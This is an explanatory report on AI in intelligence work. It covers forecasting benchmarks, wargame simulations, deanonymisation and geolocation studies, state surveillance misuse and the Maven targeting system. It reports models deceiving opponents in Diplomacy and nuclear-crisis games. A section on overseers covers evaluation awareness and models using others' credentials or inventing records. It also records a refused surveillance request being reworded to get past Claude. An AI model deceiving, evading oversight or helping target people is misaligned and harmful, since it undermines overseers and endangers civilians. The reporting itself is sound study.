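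Researchers also look at calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated if 10% of the events happen, but doesn't discriminate at all.

### How accurate human forecasters are

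*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't know how accurate their forecasts are because they don't keep track. Some of the best evidence comes from Canada, where *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found both calibration and discrimination very good. Senior analysts showed better discrimination than junior ones. The forecasts came from two teams at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The teams covered the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014).

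MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, also found the forecasts in a set of analytic products reasonably well calibrated. Events happened more often when the wording of the forecast was more certain. MITRE notes that analysts typically object strongly to having their accuracy measured.

These analysts look much better than the British ones who mostly picked the wrong tribe, perhaps partly because some of their forecasts were easy. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Mandel cites a forecast that it was "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The researchers treated this as a probability of one in ten. Few countries start a war in any given six months, so an analyst can score well by making many forecasts like this. Such forecasts can still be useful, since a minister may badly want to know that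 war is unlikely, but they make the analysts' scores hard to compare with scores from a different set of questions.

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers made much the same complaint. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they worried that the Canadian results might not be fairly comparable with earlier research, which had found political experts to be poor forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called its most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2%, "superforecasters".

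In 2013 David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reported that the project's superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. People have repeated the figure ever since, but a sentence in a newspaper column is weak evidence, and a fair comparison is difficult to arrange.

In 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts traded on the chances of events, had been more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell* (2019) replied that the market may attract analysts who like making forecasts and are better at it. The market also took exact numbers, which traditional reports don't give, and analysts who write reports are under far more pressure to account for what they say. This pressure may make them hedge. The analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were more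 underconfident on the forecasts that mattered most for policy. So the market's advantage could have come from the people who took part, the use of exact numbers or the lower stakes. Comparing AI with analysts raises the same problem, because analysts don't write reports to score well in a forecasting contest.

### Where AI stands against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict events that haven't happened yet and compares them with superforecasters. In spring 2026 superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which extrapolated that models would catch up in November.

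The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, generates smaller questions from the main one and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

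ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events, which makes them closer to intelligence work. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

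"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that a test failed to find a difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the data gave almost no sign of a gap. It was about 0.15 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, which is more consistent with superforecasters being slightly better. The institute also points out that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Since then it has compared humans and models on different questions, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

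Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this more than the institute does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, and teams beat individuals in the original project's experiments. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are also very unlike anything a foreign ministry would ask.

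Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this more widely. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken part in ForecastBench. Of those with enough resolved market questions to assess, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably did better. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the objection applies to them too. A system that simply repeated the price would have been hard to tell apart from the superforecasters on these questions. This is less reassuring for an intelligence service than for a bank, because there is no public market on what a secret Tarvian committee will decide.

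Human professionals have done better than AI bots in the tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives the bots' scores against professionals in four quarterly tournaments, with negative scores meaning that the bots did worse. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Each score has a large uncertainty, but the gap showed no sign of closing over that year.

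The models have improved a lot since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes Metaculus results showing that by May off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were still far from the professionals. Metaculus also estimated that software designed for forecasting adds the equivalent of nine months of progress in the underlying models. A specialised system may therefore be closer to the professionals than the off-the-shelf models are.

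Some papers had claimed parity with superforecasters earlier. *AIA Forecaster* called its system indistinguishable from them in November 2025, partly on the basis of 498 questions that earlier researchers had used. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims based on questions whose answers are already known, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

The best AI systems seem roughly as good as superforecasters on short-term, clearly defined questions with plenty of public information. They can also answer thousands of these questions overnight and revise their answers every hour, which no panel of humans can do. It is much less certain how accurate they are on questions about secrets, where the opponent is hiding or planting evidence.

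### Working out what a particular person believes

Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's beliefs and wishes "theory of mind". They often test it in children with false-belief puzzles. In one puzzle, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and a second doll moves the marble to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for the marble, very young children usually point to the box, because they know the marble is there.

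In 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that recent language models could solve many puzzles about what another person believes. In one, somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly answered that this person would expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. The model still answered that the person would expect chocolate. This suggests that it had learned how such stories usually go and was not keeping track of what the person could see.

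Those models are now several generations old, and people have discussed the altered puzzles so much online that a right answer from a newer model would prove little. *SimpleToM* (2024) is a more useful test. It uses situations such as a shopper picking up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. The models of the time usually answered correctly that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that the shopper would pay for the crisps. This is the more worrying weakness for an intelligence analyst, because a correct account of what Tarvia's president believes isn't much help if the analyst then wrongly predicts what the president will do.

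The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reported that the CIA had spent two years developing virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, which analysts can question. The chatbots help teams of analysts who already write profiles of leaders, using secret and public information, to help predict their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, praised the tool as quick and cheap to deploy. The agency wanted the public to know about it, which Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* describes as unusual. Futurism pointed out that the Times report left unclear how formally the CIA was using the chatbots and who had helped to build them.

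A chatbot could copy a president's favourite phrases and sense of grievance perfectly and still be wrong about what the president will do. The CIA could test its accuracy by cutting off its information at some date, asking it to forecast decisions that the real leader made afterwards, and calculating its Brier score. The agency could then compare that score with those of leadership analysts who hadn't used the tool, and of an ordinary model that had the same files but made its forecasts in the third person. If the ordinary model did just as well, the impersonation would not be improving the forecasts.

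A single leader makes few important decisions that anyone can check, so the CIA would have to pool results from many leaders before it could tell skill from luck. The chatbots would also have to differ from each other as the leaders do. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. The models did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents, according to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Chatbots with the same weakness might sound like a cautious leader and a reckless one but predict the same response from both.

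The hardest problem is probably that leaders leave behind far more public speeches than records of their private thoughts, and they give speeches partly to mislead people like CIA analysts. If Tarvia's president threatened an export ban in every speech but never meant it, a chatbot built largely on those speeches would repeat the threat. It could still help an analyst with the much less demanding task of preparing for a meeting, by raising arguments that the real president might make.

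### Choosing a move against someone who is predicting you

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to make progress, but nothing forces allies to keep their promises. AI had already reached superhuman play in a version without negotiation. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system that predicted the other players' moves. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Payne says this line of research shows both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency towards deception.

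Meta designed Cicero to play Diplomacy, but general-purpose models can now play the game too. In 2025 the media company Every had several of them play against each other, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its allies.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also tested models in 2025, on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this led to heavy losses. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. A model with a consistent style would be vulnerable to an opponent who had studied it beforehand.

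Crisis simulations add armies and the risk of escalation. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of simulated countries and found that several tended to escalate conflicts. Payne, of King's College London, reported that Lamparth and colleagues' models were significantly more aggressive than the human experts and very sensitive to small changes in how the scenario was described. He considered such tests too short or too simple to show how players build reputations and learn about each other.

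His own study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, and in three of them a model played against a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

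The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number, with nuclear threats starting at 125, the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but the models received only descriptions of the actions. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent received the result but no indication that it was accidental.

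| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with a deadline | Average forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 |

The win counts leave out the games that models played against themselves. Opponents often repeated themselves, so the forecast errors may be less impressive than they look, even though 85 points is a small part of the scale. It would help to know how well a model could have done just by predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move.

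Claude was the most effective deceiver. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, it did something more aggressive than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records of earlier turns but didn't adapt to it. GPT-5.2 attributed the broken promises to Claude's poor judgement about its own behaviour, apparently without considering that they might be deliberate.

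GPT-5.2 was cautious when a game had no deadline, and its rivals came to exploit this. In one game with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On the last turn Gemini forecast a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a wide nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Human analysts make this mistake too. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli intelligence had watched Egyptian forces exercise so often that it discounted the preparations for a real attack.

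Payne concludes that the models have a rich theory of mind. Their recorded reasoning contains many shrewd comments about opponents, but at least some may be less impressive than they look. For example, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne's briefing for one of the two countries had described the rival leader in nearly the same words, so GPT-5.2 could have repeated what it had read without inferring anything from Gemini's behaviour. The forecasts are better evidence because the models made them before seeing what the opponent did.

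At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, though only one model, Gemini, chose it deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. But under the rules, the more aggressive side gains territory, and a side that gains enough of it wins. A player that makes concessions is likely to lose, and the nuclear strikes are simulated, so they kill nobody. The result is therefore better evidence of how these models play a game with such rules than of what they would advise a real president to do.

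Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could explain part of the change in behaviour. Newer models may also play differently. The finding that a model can describe an opponent well and still miss a sudden change seems more likely to carry over to real crises, because it resembles both the *SimpleToM* result and the failures of human intelligence services. But all the opponents in Payne's games were language models, and a model that can predict another model may be worse at predicting people, such as a frightened general or a cabinet that has just split.

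### An AI's model of its own overseers

An AI system with aims of its own would have to predict what its overseers would do while they tried to predict what it would do. The overseers' task may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of models. Researchers can already measure whether a model notices that it is being tested, which is one part of predicting its overseers.

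According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, stronger models are better at detecting signs of a test, such as made-up data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular response. A scenario that passed as real with one generation of models may therefore look obviously artificial to the next.

A model can notice that it is being tested without knowing what the testers want. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

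All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because the warning itself looked like one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones and that six models is a small sample.

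These models had enough situational awareness to suspect a test, but they often misread the people who had set it. They also suspected tests in some real cases. A system waiting to misbehave unobserved could make either mistake, and so miss a real opportunity or misbehave in front of its examiners. Strategic awareness would require more, including predicting well what its overseers would do after catching it.

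A future model may know a lot about its overseers, because AI companies publish descriptions of how they test and monitor their systems. But the overseers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which no intelligence service can do with a foreign president. OpenAI already uses AI agents to do this, and the agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. If a model suspects a test every time, however, the runs will show only how it behaves when it thinks someone may be watching.

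## Finding people in open data and choosing targets

An analyst who wants to know whether Tarvia's field hospitals are real would do better to ask someone who works in one than to keep refining the estimate of what the generals would do. Tarvia has 10 million people, and a targeting officer has to find the perhaps 100 who know whether the hospitals have surgeons and blood or are just rows of tents.

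Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) divides this job into finding and fixing. Finding means identifying a person, account, building or vehicle and learning enough to know why it matters. Fixing means establishing where it is and when, precisely enough to collect more information or disrupt its activity.

The early steps are much the same whether a case officer will approach the target or an air force will strike it, but mistakes have very different consequences. A case officer who picks the wrong army pharmacist will probably realise it during the months it takes to get to know someone, whereas a missile crew has no such period of contact in which to discover the mistake.

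To turn a mass of data into a short list, the officer collects records, links those that belong to the same person, infers what is missing from them, ranks the candidates, checks the best ones against other evidence, and nominates a few for someone else to act on. Suppose a pseudonymous user of a Tarvian motoring forum complains about driving a refrigerated army lorry to the border every week. The officer links that account to a named army pharmacist on a professional networking site and infers that the lorry carries blood. The officer then ranks the pharmacist near the top of the list, checks that they still have the job, and passes the name to a case officer.

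None of this requires secret data. Anthropic argues that the cost of labour has protected most people from such attention, because the data is often free or cheap but an experienced analyst's time is not. If so, AI could change a great deal without being better than a good analyst, as long as it is much cheaper and doesn't make too many mistakes.

### Inferring what people don't state

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether language models could work out personal details from ordinary posts. The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and looked for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and location. They read the comments themselves and recorded 1,066 answers they were fairly sure of. They then tested whether nine models could reach the same answers.

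GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the researchers' answers with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and occupation at 71.6%. Many of the clues were small. In one example, a commuter mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

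These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong. They also cover only details that a human had inferred, so they are weak evidence about people who reveal less. The more important finding for a targeting officer was probably Staab and colleagues' estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human labellers did.

### Linking a pseudonym to a name

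Knowing that a forum user is a pharmacist in a border town narrows the search, but a case officer needs a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply one. It measured recall, the share of the people who could be found that the system finds, and precision, the share of the system's answers that are right.

In the first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and declined to answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

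In the second experiment, the researchers worked in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A model summarised each account, and software picked out the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the most likely match, and a stronger one checked that choice and gave a confidence rating. Accepting only the most confident answers raised precision but lowered recall. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%, and the similarity search alone found 4.4%.

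Everyone in these two experiments had publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably less careful than someone with a reason to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that real recall may be lower. A harder test, which used only Reddit users' film reviews, showed that someone who posts a lot is much easier to find, even if no single post reveals much. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

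The researchers expect precision to hold up better than recall, because a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for the Tarvian forum, where a counterintelligence officer could invent a talkative lorry driver to see who makes contact. None of the experiments included accounts designed to mislead the searcher.

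Anthropic tested a similar skill, working out which accounts belong to the same person, on 200 invented cases set among protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best, but on the easy and medium cases it had little advantage over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. AI wrote the posts, and Anthropic warns that they don't read naturally, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting how well they would do on real people.

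### Locating photographs and posts

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public data, has been testing AI on photographs since 2023. That year GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published Bellingcat's finding that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could imitate a human researcher's method but could not work out where a photograph was taken on its own. By June 2025 the AI had improved. In 500 trials with 25 of the staff's holiday photographs, OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, though Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, still beat most of the models.

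Two months later Bellingcat gave 24 models 20 of the same photographs and scored their answers from 0 to 10. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to recognise a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The newly released GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, and the stronger versions of GPT-5 put the Dutch beach in France. Twenty photographs are too few to rank 24 models reliably, but the test showed that a newer model can be worse at geolocation.

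Anthropic's 2026 test was much larger, with 6,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. The models could not search the web or see the location data in the files. Anthropic compared the results with earlier ones from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a street scene.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
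| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photographs. The GeoGuessr players had the advantage of being able to look around the scene. But the models' images may have been easier, because people tend to photograph notable things, while GeoGuessr often places players on an ordinary road. Even the best model was more than a kilometre off three times in four, which is accurate enough to find the city a pharmacist lives in but not the building.

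Models can also locate people from text. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, taken from a public collection made in 2010. The best median error was 20 km. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic attributes 23 of those to luck, and 95 of the 135 had mentioned something like a student hall or a street name. Several times the models tried to work out who a user was, although the task was only to say where the user lived. Once, two models took a surname from a post mourning a grandmother, searched family records for it, and ended up about 90 km from the right place. A model may therefore identify people as a step towards some other goal without being asked to, though this isn't evidence that the models had an aim of their own, since identifying users served the task.

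A wrong location can spoil the rest of an investigation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that a model that got the place wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too. A checker therefore needs to see the model's reasons as well as its answer, and to know what good reasons look like. Georgia Tech (2026) describes one attempt to collect examples of good reasoning, in which three top human geolocators recorded how they reasoned about 500 images each. Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, is relaxed about the move to AI, and compared it to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which does the same job faster but still leaves someone to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

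### Rare people and false alarms

Checking gets much harder when the people a service wants are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million Tarvians know about the field hospitals, and the service has some data on every Tarvian and a test for whether someone knows. The test has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99 of the 100 people who know. It also has a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 1% of everyone else.

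The test also wrongly flags one per cent of the other 9,999,900 people, which is 99,999. It therefore flags 100,098 people in total, 99 of them correctly. Anyone on the list has about a one in a thousand chance of knowing anything about the hospitals, even though the test is "99% accurate" in both senses.

Further evidence helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that the people who fooled the first test are no more likely than anyone else to fool the second. This is what happens if the service applies more tests, each as good as the first, to whoever is still on the list:

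| After | Right | Wrong | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Second test | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Third test | 97 | 10 | 91% |

Real tests are rarely independent. If the first test flagged army vets because they buy surgical supplies, a second test that also looks at purchases will flag many of them again. If the second test also flags half of the first test's false alarms, about 50,000 wrong names remain, and only 0.2% of the names on the list are correct.

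Human reviewers could read the files instead, but at ten minutes per file, the first list would take one person more than eight years. Reviewers who recognise 90% of the right people and wrongly approve 5% of the others would still pass on 89 right names and 5,000 wrong ones. AI could make thorough checking affordable. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, investigating everyone on the list would cost $100,000 to $400,000. But a model that uses the same records as the first test will often make the same mistakes as that test.

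Searching fewer people usually works better. If the officer looks only at 10,000 army medical and transport staff, and 90 of the 100 people who know are among them, the original test flags 89 of them, along with 99 wrong people. Narrowing the search leaves out the other ten who know, but nearly half the list is now right.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for their own problem, in which π is the share of the people searched for who have a true match:

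precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + π × wrong matches + (1 − π) × false alarms)

"Wrong matches" is the share of people with a true match for whom the system returns someone else, and "false alarms" is the share of people with no match for whom it returns anyone. The Tarvian test is a simple case in which π is 0.00001, recall is 0.99, wrong matches are 0 and false alarms are 0.01.

The researchers report that their method still had a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. The result is striking but rests on a fairly small test. At that recall and precision, a system can make only about one false alarm per million people without a match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such people. A single false alarm among them would have cut precision to about 4%. So the method made no false alarms in about 5,000 tries at its strictest setting, which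 is good, but the test is too small to show how many it would make in a million.

A case officer can tolerate low recall, because one well-placed pharmacist may be enough. So could an AI system seeking human help for its own purposes. It could search only public data, ignore every doubtful case, and still find someone. A government that wants a complete watch list has to accept either many false alarms or many gaps.

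### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how people working for or with several governments used the company's Claude models for surveillance. One group of accounts seems to have belonged to a Chinese intelligence desk for religious affairs. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

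The people under investigation included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some were private citizens. An operator chose the subjects, supplied the material and set the templates, which included a space for anything the state might use to pressure the person. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages, then drafted and formatted dossiers and daily digests. The operator told it to write from China's standpoint.

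Anthropic could see what the users asked for and what Claude produced. It inferred the link to the Chinese government from the choice of subjects, the official style of the documents, signs that the users were in China, and one user's mention of being an information security officer for the state. This is fairly strong evidence of what the desk was doing. The claim about the missing teams of analysts is harder to judge, because the detailed account of the case gives no staff numbers and doesn't explain how Anthropic learned the unit's earlier size. The figure of thousands of investigations a month measures output, and nobody outside knows how many of the dossiers were accurate or what happened to the people in them.

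Other users used Claude to help choose targets. An Iranian unit used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. A student at a Chinese police academy asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning. The same report also describes a user who found people and then tried to recruit them.

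In Mali, AI was used mostly to write surveillance software. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer when people have met in secret. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers.

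The dossiers come from models that run on the service's own computers, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but not the finished platform. For the same reason, Anthropic knows a lot about how the software works but very little about how officers use it. Anthropic gives no error rates for any of the features. If the feature that infers secret meetings wrongly flagged just one SIM card in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 25,000 cards.

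Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the cases, most of which involve groups that the same governments have pursued for decades. But lower costs could still change who gets investigated. An office that can afford thousands of investigations a month will reach people a smaller staff never would have, including some of the private citizens in the Chinese case. Klein also said that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

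### How AI nominates targets for strikes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone footage and other data than its staff could look at. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles in video and satellite pictures, and the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines the results with other intelligence on one screen. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, described the display in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots with details such as what is at each location and whether it is friendly.

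According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system also classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had built into the system, ranked the targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Commanders still decide what to hit.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had done the planning for twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had in six months for an earlier war with Iraq. Sankar was promoting a product, but the pace of the war with Iran does suggest that planning took much less labor. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, starting on 28 February 2026, and about 11,000 in the first month. At an error rate of 1%, about 110 of those 11,000 targets would have been mistakes.

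The published accuracy figures are much lower than 99%, though they measure something narrower. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. According to Military Times, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%. The software has probably improved since then, but even a system that identified every object correctly could nominate the wrong target, because a picture of a building doesn't always show who uses it now.

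### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, later satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and painted playground markings in 2018.

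An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its replacement is years late.

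The US normally selects fixed sites like this one long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of targets that the military has compiled over decades. Lawyers examine the list, and human reviewers check it again in the last day or two before a strike. Former officials told Albergotti that people had made the mistake and that AI might well have caught it, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

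Later reporting suggests that AI may have contributed to the strike. In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, citing anonymous officials. They said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing the same account, adds that Maven had helped reduce work on the target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had recently cut those teams.

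According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. President Trump has said he doesn't think the US was to blame. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

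These accounts can be reconciled. There is no sign that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school by itself, and people made the original error. But the software let staff prepare targets much faster than they could check them, and some staff seem to have assumed that the software was checking them. Apparently nobody had asked a model to look for signs that the building was a school, though it would probably have found some.

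### Whether AI has made strikes more accurate

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so the record beyond Minab is hard to assess. Shabibi describes a 2019 strike during the raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim.

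In this case the software detected a vehicle, as it was designed to do, but it could not show the commander who was inside. Someone still had to judge that in the middle of a raid, and the detection may have made the vehicle seem more suspicious than it was.

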